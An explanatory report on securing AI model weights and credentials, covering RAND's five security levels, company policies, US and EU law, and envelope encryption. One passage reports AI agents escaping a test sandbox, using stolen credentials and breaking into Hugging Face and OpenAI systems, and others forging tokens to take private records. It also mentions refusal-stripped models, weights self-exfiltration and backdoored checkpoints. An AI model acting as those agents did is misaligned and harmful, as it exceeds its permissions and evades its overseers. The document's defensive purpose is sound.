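# Protecting AI model weights and developer credentials from theft: encryption, access control and the limits of "unhackable" claims

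## What is being protected, and who wants to steal it?

A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training an AI model holds the result as a set of files, and anyone who copies those files has the model too. So the company protects the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. It also protects its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity to a computer. A thief with the right credential may be able to download the weights as an employee would, without having to break anything.

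### Why a model is a file

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The values it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, or weights. These are mostly random at the start of training. The training program then runs the model on trillions of words of text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. What the model learns is stored in the weights.

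Model weights are numbers, and a computer stores them in files, as it does photographs or payroll records. A copy works as well as the original, copying leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been taken.

The size of the files follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. It takes up two terabytes at two bytes each, a common format, and about 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, which some compressed versions use. A small model with eight billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Developers of closed models rarely publish their parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate. The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), whose study of weight theft is the basis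 for much later work, estimated that the most capable models take up terabytes, based partly on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The weights are an AI company's most concentrated asset, but they are also one of the easier ones to protect. Their size helps, because a terabyte takes time to move and shows up in network traffic, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that workshop participants thought some of the most valuable ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the whole weight file, as RAND points out, so a company can restrict access to it without stopping their work.

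### What a thief gains, and still lacks

RAND argues for putting the weights first because running a stolen model costs far less than building one. To reproduce a frontier model, a rival needs the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements used to build it, while a thief needs only enough computing power to run it and its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words). At that rate, a thief could generate about 15 trillion tokens for what it cost to train GPT-4. These figures are old, but newer accounts suggest that the gap is, if anything, larger. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which retells a Financial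 Times investigation, reports billions of dollars of investment behind the most powerful models.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy. Other safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, are in the weights themselves, but whoever holds the weights can alter them. People readily do this to models whose developers have published the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, counted more than 8,000 entries on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the jargon for a model whose refusals somebody has removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects a stolen closed model to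 carry the same risks as a published one, possibly with no mitigations at all, and notes that closed models are more capable on average.

Theft is not a concern for models whose weights anyone may download, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot and some models from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. RAND leaves such models out because securing one copy of them does no good. The weights that need protection from theft are those of closed models and private fine-tunes, which are models that somebody has trained further for a particular purpose. If a hospital or bank fine-tunes a published model on its own records, it owns weights that exist nowhere else and that may reproduce pieces of those records.

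Free models also make closed models less valuable to steal, because a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one. According to CBS News, Moonshot itself says that Kimi K3 trails the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models in some categories. The advantage is therefore real, but probably much smaller than the closed models' training costs suggest.

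A thief also needs hardware and software to turn a stolen file into a working service. A one-terabyte model needs roughly a terabyte of fast memory just to hold its weights, which in practice means several data-center chips working together, and serving many users takes far more. It also needs software that spreads the calculation over those chips and handles many requests at once. Developers tune this software to their own hardware, so a thief has to adapt public tools or write new ones. These requirements are a nuisance for a state or a large company but may be prohibitive for a lone hacker, who could still sell the file or post it online.

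A thief will find it harder to make up for missing know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the weight file, which gives "immediate, deployable capability", from the techniques that let an organization build one model after another. Weights reveal some of those techniques, but by no means all. The stolen model also stays the same while the developer goes on to build better ones. The same study cites an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, matching a stolen model from scratch will take an eighth as much computing power after two years. This matters much more to a thief who wants to compete commercially than to one who wants a single dangerous ability, which the model will still have when better models exist.

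### Credentials

A credential is anything that proves to a system who is making a request. Passwords are the most familiar kind, but programs use others. An access token gives access to particular systems, often for a limited time. A signing key lets its holder mark software or a message as genuine. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service through its application programming interface (API), the connection the service provides for other programs, and links that use to an account for billing.

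Suppose an engineer at an AI company pastes a credential into a script, and the script ends up in a folder that outsiders can read. The same mistake can lead to different losses, depending on what the credential opens. If it opens the storage where the company keeps its trained models, whoever finds it can copy the weights. If it opens a customer database, they can copy customers' conversations and files. If it is an API key, they can run any amount of work on the company's account, and the company learns of it from the bill.

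A breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how an intruder can use stolen credentials to reach more systems. Somebody uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the intruder collected cloud credentials there and moved into other internal clusters over one weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but when it disclosed the breach it was still checking whether the intruder had taken customer or partner data.

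RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, grouped into nine categories, and a company that guards against only one category remains open to the other eight. Misuse of existing credentials is one category. The list also covers bribery, compromised suppliers, forgotten extra copies of the data and physical break-ins.

### The vocabulary of access

Encryption turns readable data into data that looks random, and a secret number called the decryption key turns it back. A thief who steals an encrypted weight file can't use the model without the key, so the company has to guard a key of a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte of weights. But a chip ordinarily needs the readable weights to compute with them, which leaves them unencrypted while the model runs. Special hardware areas called trusted execution environments aim to protect the weights during that time.

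Authentication checks whether a person or program is who or what it claims to be, and authorization determines what it may then do. A company with strong authentication can still have weak authorization, for example if it reliably identifies an intern but lets the intern download its flagship model. A thief with a stolen credential can pass authentication as its owner, and then only authorization limits the damage.

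A threat model specifies which attackers a defence should stop and what means they have. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a skilled and persistent group that has already broken into a server running the model and can read the unencrypted weights. The group has nobody on the premises to carry the data out on a drive, so it has to send the data over the network, through the answers the server gives to users. Even a good defence against this group does nothing to stop an employee who carries the weights out on a drive. Security claims are therefore hard to evaluate when they leave out the threat model.

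### The attackers

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can bring to a single operation, and defines five matching security levels for defenders. The lowest class consists of opportunists. It includes amateurs, each roughly one person with some training, a few days and up to $1,000, as well as experienced hackers who attack targets indiscriminately. The next class is a capable professional working alone for several weeks with up to $10,000. Attackers in these two classes seldom set out to steal a frontier model. They look for anything left exposed, such as an API key they can use at someone else's expense.

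RAND describes a criminal group as something like ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to $1 million and a large stock of attack tools built beforehand. Most such groups could make little use of a terabyte-sized model themselves, but they can extort the owner or look for a buyer.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as the syndicates because they already have access, although they usually have far less money and skill. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that this one was serious. In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to the court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to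 Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and they concern conversations and documents rather than weights.

The case would be hard to classify because it involves an insider, a would-be competitor and a person close to a state. RAND's scheme classifies attackers by their means, regardless of motive, so it has no separate class for competitors. A rival firm has the most to gain commercially from stolen weights because it has the hardware and engineers to use them at once. It could also lose a lot in court, and it has cheaper options, such as hiring people who know how the model works or training its own model on the other's outputs.

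States are the hardest attackers to stop and the hardest to assess. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest of them as having extensive resources, state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. As indications of scale, RAND cites 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011 and an FBI director's implication that China has more than 175,000 hackers. RAND also warns against the common practice of judging a defence by how much an attack would cost. An attack that would cost $500,000 to develop from nothing costs a state little extra if it built the tool years ago for another purpose, so a company can't assume it is safe from attackers unwilling to spend that much.

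It is unclear how often anyone has stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft was known as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one and arguably two leaks of models that were among the best of their time, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These statements are consistent if a leak by someone who already had the files does not count as theft. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of never became public, so the lack of publicly documented thefts is weak evidence that states have not stolen weights.

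The newest kind of attacker is an AI agent acting without authorization. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, and many of them broke into Hugging Face. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* gives OpenAI's account of 21 July 2026, in which OpenAI's own models were running with reduced refusals in an internal test of hacking skill and escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to reach Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for solutions to the test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

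Models have also hacked systems when, unlike in the test, their task didn't ask for it. In October, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) described OpenAI models that were assigned to look up public data but instead broke into the live systems, forged access tokens and took non-public records. Such an agent is more like an insider than a burglar, because it starts work inside the developer's network, often with credentials the developer gave it. The weights it runs on may be a few machines away. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists threat models for "AI self-attacks", in which a system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, among the ten most cost-effective pieces of work in the field.

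## How is protection graded, and what have companies and lawmakers committed to?

A company has to choose which attackers it means to stop, because security that keeps out an amateur may not delay an intelligence agency for long, and security that might stop the agency would slow down every researcher. The company also needs some idea of what stopping those attackers takes. The five security levels in RAND's 2024 study, SL1 to SL5, match each class of attacker with a list of defences. Later standards and at least one company's safety policy build on this scale.

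### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND defined each level by the most capable attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. The researchers then drew up a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum controls they estimate a company would need, including all those from the levels below. The people, time and money in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

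| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 | A second proof of identity besides the password; access only for people who need it |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
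| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by more than one person for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights while a chip computes with them |
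| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. Its threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3 the company has to assume that an attacker already has undetected access, either by working there or by exploiting a flaw nobody else knows about. So it cuts the number of people who can access the weights and gives the rest a narrow interface. At SL4 it builds the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software, which may require changing how it sets up its data centers.

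SL4 and SL5 both cover attacks by the same states. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 SL4-size operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-size ones, which they reserve for their highest priorities. A company that stops at SL4 is therefore assuming that stealing its weights is not among those priorities for any of these states.

RAND also recommends independent layers of security, meaning that an attacker who breaks one layer is no closer to breaking the next. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. As an illustration, if an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two would be one in a hundred, and the chance of getting through four would be one in ten thousand. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent. If all four rely on the same administrator's password,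 an attacker who has that password could get through all of them.

RAND's definitions do not guarantee protection. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, though at SL2 and SL4 this applies only to most of their operations. RAND words SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers' operations.

### Where the levels come from

The researchers began by listing 38 ways to get at weights, which they call attack vectors. These include exploiting outdated software, placing a spy among job applicants, and seizing the building with soldiers. The researchers included an attack if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system. They also included attacks that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said had happened in secret. Some of the attacks cost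 less than even specialists expect. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only common defences, roughly SL1. An attack succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Where a class contains very different attackers, as SL3's does, the score is for whichever is best at that attack.

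RAND assigns controls to security levels largely based on these scores. If experts give an attack a 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but a 3 for criminal syndicates, RAND puts the controls against it in SL3, the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. The experts rated eight of the 38 attacks infeasible for everyone up to the syndicates but feasible for states. A company that plans only for criminals can therefore overlook all eight and still meet its own standards.

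A low score for a single operation can still mean a high risk over time. If 20 groups make independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. RAND points out this problem but doesn't convert its scores into percentages, so nobody can do this calculation for a real company from the published table.

The scores are judgements based on RAND's interviews with 32 experts, including six government specialists in national security and 14 people then working at frontier AI companies. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers describe the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average, and they threw out opinions that known cases contradicted. They settled the final benchmarks through further discussion with experts,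 not with a formula.

The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers. They agreed much less about spying, break-ins and compromised suppliers, and even less about what states can do. They also disagreed little about the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks, and their disputes over SL3 were about details. At the highest levels, some experts thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. These views can't both be close to right, and RAND couldn't choose between them based on the interviews. The lower levels, where less is at stake, are therefore better supported than the higher ones.

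Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests building better interfaces, so that researchers can work with a model without being able to copy it.

RAND gives several reasons, besides the secrecy of state operations, to think its scores understate the threat. Specialists don't know every attack that states have developed. The analysis also assumes the thief is a foreign government working in secret. A company whose own government is willing to use its police or spies against it would find the weights much harder to protect.

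### From benchmarks to engineering standards

The 2024 benchmarks describe each control in only a few words, so engineers must work out many of the details themselves. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) specifies 262 controls for the middle level, to protect against 31 highly feasible attacks. The researchers designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

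The controls are adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that high-security organizations commonly use. Many entries in the catalogue contain blanks for the organization to fill in. One entry, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organization decide which ones. A company could choose only trivial actions and still satisfy the entry. A version written for model weights can prevent this by specifying that copying or moving weights requires two people's approval.

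A specification for AI also has to cover risks that general standards miss. During a long training run, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model in its current state, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by a US think tank, found that existing standards do too little to control access to the systems that store these checkpoints. NIST's own draft guidance covers attacks on suppliers, the added risks of training one model across several data centers, and attempts to copy a model by querying it in bulk, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of the draft.

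SL5 takes much longer to prepare for. The SL5 standard, dated March 2026, is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) by Thiergart and colleagues, who belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, so the draft covers only the controls that a company has to begin years ahead.

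Companies have to plan early for some of the draft's requirements. The draft requires rooms based on the rules US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a nearby spy could otherwise pick up. Builders have to include much of this from the start. The draft also calls for AI processors that can protect a model even when an attacker has taken over the machine they sit in. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, so a company has to request them while the chip is still being designed. Vetting staff and checking suppliers also take a long time, because a company has to build the organizations that do it.

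SL5's network design would greatly change daily work. The company would cut off its development network from the outside world and keep the weights in even more isolated areas inside it, which the draft calls weight enclaves. Each enclave would sit in a single building and run only tested and signed code. Nobody could type in commands there to try things out, which is how a lot of AI research happens now. Researchers would run experiments elsewhere on the network. Data beyond a set limit could leave an enclave only on encrypted drives carried by hand. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

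The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant buildings would withstand an attack by a state. According to the draft, no current method reliably detects data that an attacker has doctored to corrupt a model. The draft treats a model that tries to steal its own weights as a kind of insider threat, but it doesn't yet include controls specific to that threat. This omission looks more serious after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

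It also concentrates on development and internal use, whereas most AI companies earn their money by serving customers over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses this gap, though only with a design, for a purpose-built SL5 facility that would run models that are already trained. The facility would be divided into strictly separated parts. Some of the links between them would be data diodes, devices that physically limit data to traveling in one direction.

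Much of the method comes from governments, but companies can't simply copy how governments work. In a talk to AI researchers, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that US security clearances take too long for the industry and that a large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also said that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. She still thought that SL5, unlike the levels below it, would require industry and government to work together. RAND had similarly judged in 2024 that SL5 was impossible at the time and would likely require help from the national security community.

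### Why know-how is harder to protect

Even if a company secures its weights perfectly, someone can still steal the techniques it used to make them. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to cover what they call algorithmic insights: better training methods, new model designs and tricks for running models cheaply. With 20 experts, they identified 44 ways to steal such knowledge.

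Such knowledge is small enough to memorize, and it is also hard to keep in one place. A company can store its weights on a few closely watched servers, but a training recipe can exist in a program, a design document and its authors' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Engineers across the company may also need the recipe for their work.

This changes which attackers matter, because the experts rated several attacks on insights as feasible even for amateurs, including tricking employees, finding exposed credentials and exploiting former employees. They worried most about people, such as a researcher who unintentionally gives away too much at a conference or party. An attacker can also learn a lot from methods that would be only a first step towards stealing weights, such as reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. A company's AI coding assistant with access to all the code can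 reveal a secret project to a colleague who has no permission to see it.

The main defence is compartmentalization, dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make these divisions stricter at each level. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict remote work, travel and ordinary conversation between researchers. These restrictions are a greater burden than securing a file, because research depends on people talking to one another. They don't try to settle which insights justify that burden, but they say a company needs to protect its weights first.

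A stolen training recipe is worth little to a group without the chips, data and engineers to use it, though the group could sell it to someone who has them. It could be worth more than a stolen model to a rival company or a state with its own AI program, which can reuse it in every model it builds.

### What companies have promised

Several AI companies publish policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions they will take if a model has them. Security is usually one of the precautions. RAND found in 2024 that these policies called for security in proportion to the risk but didn't yet contain concrete plans for it. The 2025 editions went further, some much further than others.

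The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was among the most explicit about which attackers it covered. The company committed to protecting certain models against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. It excluded states that target the company specifically, a small number of other groups with similar resources, and insiders with sophisticated means or unusually extensive access. This is roughly SL3 without those insiders. xAI's 2025 policy aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers, which leaves out SL4 and SL5.

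Google DeepMind's policy used RAND's scale. Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, criticizes the company in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for planning only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2, by definition, does not cover attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders. The criticism is fair for those models, but the policy recommended stronger security for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The company was evidently more concerned about stolen models being used to build AI than to build weapons.

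Nevo criticizes OpenAI more harshly, finding that its 2025 framework contained no commitment to any concrete security measure, benchmark or process, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. In its own 2025 framework, Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a few experts and to protect them against theft, but only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta didn't specify which attackers the protection should stop, so an outsider would have trouble showing that it had broken the promise.

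None of these texts committed anyone to stopping a determined state, which is consistent with RAND's view that nobody could do it yet. When a company names the attackers it can't stop, outsiders can plan for them. A company's actual security may be stronger or weaker than it promises, and because the policies are voluntary, the company can weaken its policy in the next edition.

Nevo gives two reasons why competition won't close the gap. A company bears only part of the damage if somebody steals or tampers with its model, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. And a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind them. He proposes that the US government develop the missing technology and build SL5 data centers, which it would own and private partners would help run. He expects the data centers to cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo helped create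 the scale and is now arguing for public money to reach its top level, but his point about damage to others doesn't depend on the scale.

### What the law requires

A law can require a company to describe its security, to follow its own description, or to meet a particular standard. These duties are easy to confuse because under each one the company publishes a document with a chapter on security.

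California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly imposes duties of the first two kinds. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. They must follow it and may not make materially false statements about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

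SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of protection. A company that openly plans to stop only amateurs, and does so, would meet its duties to publish a plan and follow it. The law does make false security claims riskier, and it lets outsiders compare companies' plans, though only partly, because companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security.

SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, including unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury. That clause wouldn't require a company to report that a spy had copied a model if nobody was hurt.

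New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar to California's law. Both rely on the company's own published framework, and neither requires a particular level of protection on RAND's scale. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't specify what is adequate. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers and fine them.

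The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, offers companies one way to comply. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, outsiders who are not states, and any others it expects. It can meet this goal with the measures the Code lists, such as keeping a register of every place that holds the weights, encrypting the weights and having outsiders test the defences, or with others that achieve the same goal. The minimum is therefore somewhere near SL3 in the attackers it covers, but companies still have considerable say over whether to plan for attacks by states.

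The Code exempts models that are less capable than a model whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from them. Signatories also commit to reporting serious breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them, even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The Act still applies to developers that haven't signed, and they have to show another way that their protection is adequate.

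### Do the lists measure security or paperwork?

A company could put every control on a list in place and still be easy to rob. For example, it might require two people to approve each copy of the weights, but the second person might click "approve" without looking. An auditor who checks only whether the rule exists would pass the company, even though the rule wouldn't stop a thief. Long lists can make this worse if security engineers spend their time collecting evidence for 262 controls instead of looking for a forgotten server that none of them covers.

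RAND's researchers raised part of this problem themselves, writing that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organization's own needs and towards a fixed set of requirements. They noted that general security frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels for this reason. They kept the levels because, without a shared scale, companies can differ widely on what counts as secure. That may be acceptable when only the company's own money is at risk, but a stolen frontier model could harm people who had no say in how the company protected it.

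RAND also says that its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. A company may reach the same level by other means. Read this way, the benchmarks are most useful as a warning, because a company that falls short of them in many places probably can't stop the attackers in question, whatever it claims. RAND adds that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another.

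The lists also require companies to test their defences. From SL2, a company has to let outsiders examine them. At SL3, it has to pay for a red team, people authorized to attack its systems, and give them its designs and source code. SL4 adds repeated test attempts to steal the weights. A company that takes these tests seriously will find out whether its other controls work, which answers much of the objection for the lower levels.

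It is unclear whether lawmakers could turn the lists into rules without losing this benefit. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards and identified four elements, including leadership, that such a regime needs to promote security as well as compliance. A regulator that accepted a completed checklist instead of a red team's findings would bring back the original problem.

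The reply is weakest for SL5. A commercial red team can imitate a criminal syndicate fairly well, but it doesn't have 1,000 specialists, a billion dollars or tools that are years ahead of public knowledge. Nevo therefore proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Without such exercises, a company could complete the whole SL5 list but have no way to test it against the attackers RAND wrote it for.

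## How does encryption protect weights in storage and on the network?

The EU's Code of Practice lists encrypting the weights as a measure, and an auditor can easily check whether a company does it. But the auditor learns little from this check about who can read the files, because that depends on who can use the keys. A model passes through several systems between training and use, and its encryption keys change along the way.

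### Two kinds of cipher

A symmetric cipher is an encryption method that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual choice is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is fast enough for files of many terabytes. Its strongest version, AES-256, has a 256-bit key, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

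Public-key cryptography uses two related keys, a public key that the owner publishes and a private key that the owner keeps secret. It is too slow to encrypt a terabyte, so it is used for two smaller jobs. In key establishment, two machines agree on a shared symmetric key, even if somebody is listening to everything they send. In digital signing, the owner of the private key creates a signature for a file, and anyone with the public key can check it. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are the most widely used public-key methods.

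### From the training cluster to the inference server

Suppose a company is training a model with one trillion parameters and saves a checkpoint every few hours. The weights are readable in the chips' memory during training. A checkpoint has to include both the weights and the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, so it can be several times larger than the finished model.

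The checkpoint first travels from the training machines to storage servers, commonly over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web browsing. The storage server identifies itself with a signed certificate, then the two machines agree on a new symmetric key and use it to encrypt the data with AES or a similar cipher. Only those two machines hold the key, and they discard it afterwards. Operators often leave the links between the training chips unencrypted, because these links carry far more data and any delay slows training. Anyone who tapped these links could therefore read the data.

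TLS protects the file only until it reaches the storage server, which encrypts it again before writing it to disk. If the storage provider holds the key, this encryption stops someone who steals a drive, but the provider's systems can still read the file. An AI company can prevent this by encrypting the checkpoint with a key it controls before sending it, so that the provider has only ciphertext, the unreadable output of a cipher.

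When the company releases the model, the machines that run it for users, called inference servers, download the file over a connection encrypted with a new TLS key, possibly from another city. Each server obtains the file's decryption key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into its chips. The weights are then readable again, unless the company uses a trusted execution environment.

### Envelope encryption

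Companies usually manage the keys to stored files through envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the file and a second key encrypts the first. The second key, the master key, stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes with keys but is designed never to release them. A key service controls access to the module. Saving and loading a checkpoint then works as follows:

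1. The training program asks the key service for a new data key. The service returns the key in two forms, one readable and one that the module has encrypted, or "wrapped", with the master key.
2. The program encrypts the checkpoint with the readable data key and then erases that key from its memory.
3. It stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted checkpoint.
4. To load the model, an inference server sends the wrapped key to the key service and proves its identity. The service looks up whether that identity may unwrap this key, and it records the request.
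5. If the rules allow it, the module unwraps the data key, the service returns it, and the server decrypts the checkpoint.

With two keys, the module handles only a few dozen bytes instead of terabytes. Each checkpoint can also have its own data key, so that a leaked data key exposes only that checkpoint.

Suppose one thief steals a disk with the checkpoint on it and another steals the credential of a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. The disk contains a terabyte of ciphertext and a wrapped data key. The first thief can't guess the key or unwrap it without the module, so the disk is useless.

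The second thief has the account that the inference servers use. That account has permission to download the file from the storage system and get the data key from the key service, so the thief can read the weights without attacking AES. In many cloud systems, the storage service gets the key and decrypts the file itself, so the thief may not even notice that the file was encrypted.

So the company has to guard both the small key and every identity that is allowed to use it. These identities might include the inference servers, the software that installs new models on them, the engineers who can log in as that software, and the administrators who can edit the key service's rules and so give themselves access. A company that reports only that it uses AES-256 leaves out how it controls access to the key, which is what most thieves would attack.

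The data key is also much easier to smuggle out than the file, since its 32 bytes fit on a scrap of paper. A thief who already has the ciphertext, perhaps from a badly guarded backup, needs only the key to decrypt the weights.

Envelope encryption still lets the company limit the damage. The company can let storage administrators read only ciphertext and let key administrators manage keys without access to the storage, so a thief needs both kinds of access. It can also make forgotten copies unreadable by destroying every copy of their data key. But accidentally losing the master key can make the company's own model unreadable too, so the company needs a backup of that key and must guard the backup as well.

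### Changing keys after a theft

Rotation means replacing a key, either on a schedule or after a suspected leak. With envelope encryption, a company can create a new master key and re-encrypt every data key with it, without re-encrypting terabytes of weights. This helps if the old master key has leaked and the thief hasn't yet used it. It does nothing against a thief who has a data key, because the same data key still opens the file. The company would have to re-encrypt the checkpoint with a new data key and delete the old version, and the thief could still decrypt any copy they had already taken.

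Revocation withdraws a permission or disables a key, so that the key service refuses later requests. It has no effect on an already decrypted copy, which can be read without a key. At ten gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to download, so revoking the key an hour later is too late to protect that model. Revocation does protect the checkpoints the thief hasn't reached yet, including those of the next model. The security module helps because the thief can use the master key only through the key service, and loses that access when the company closes the account.

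### Signed checkpoints

An intruder may want to alter a model rather than copy it, for example by replacing a checkpoint with one that misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. Common AES modes can detect changes made without the data key, but anyone who has that key can encrypt an altered file so that it passes the check.

A signature makes it harder for an intruder to substitute a doctored checkpoint. The company's release system computes a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a private key that only the release system can use. Before loading the file, an inference server recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the public key. The server rejects a doctored checkpoint even if the intruder had full access to the storage and the data key.

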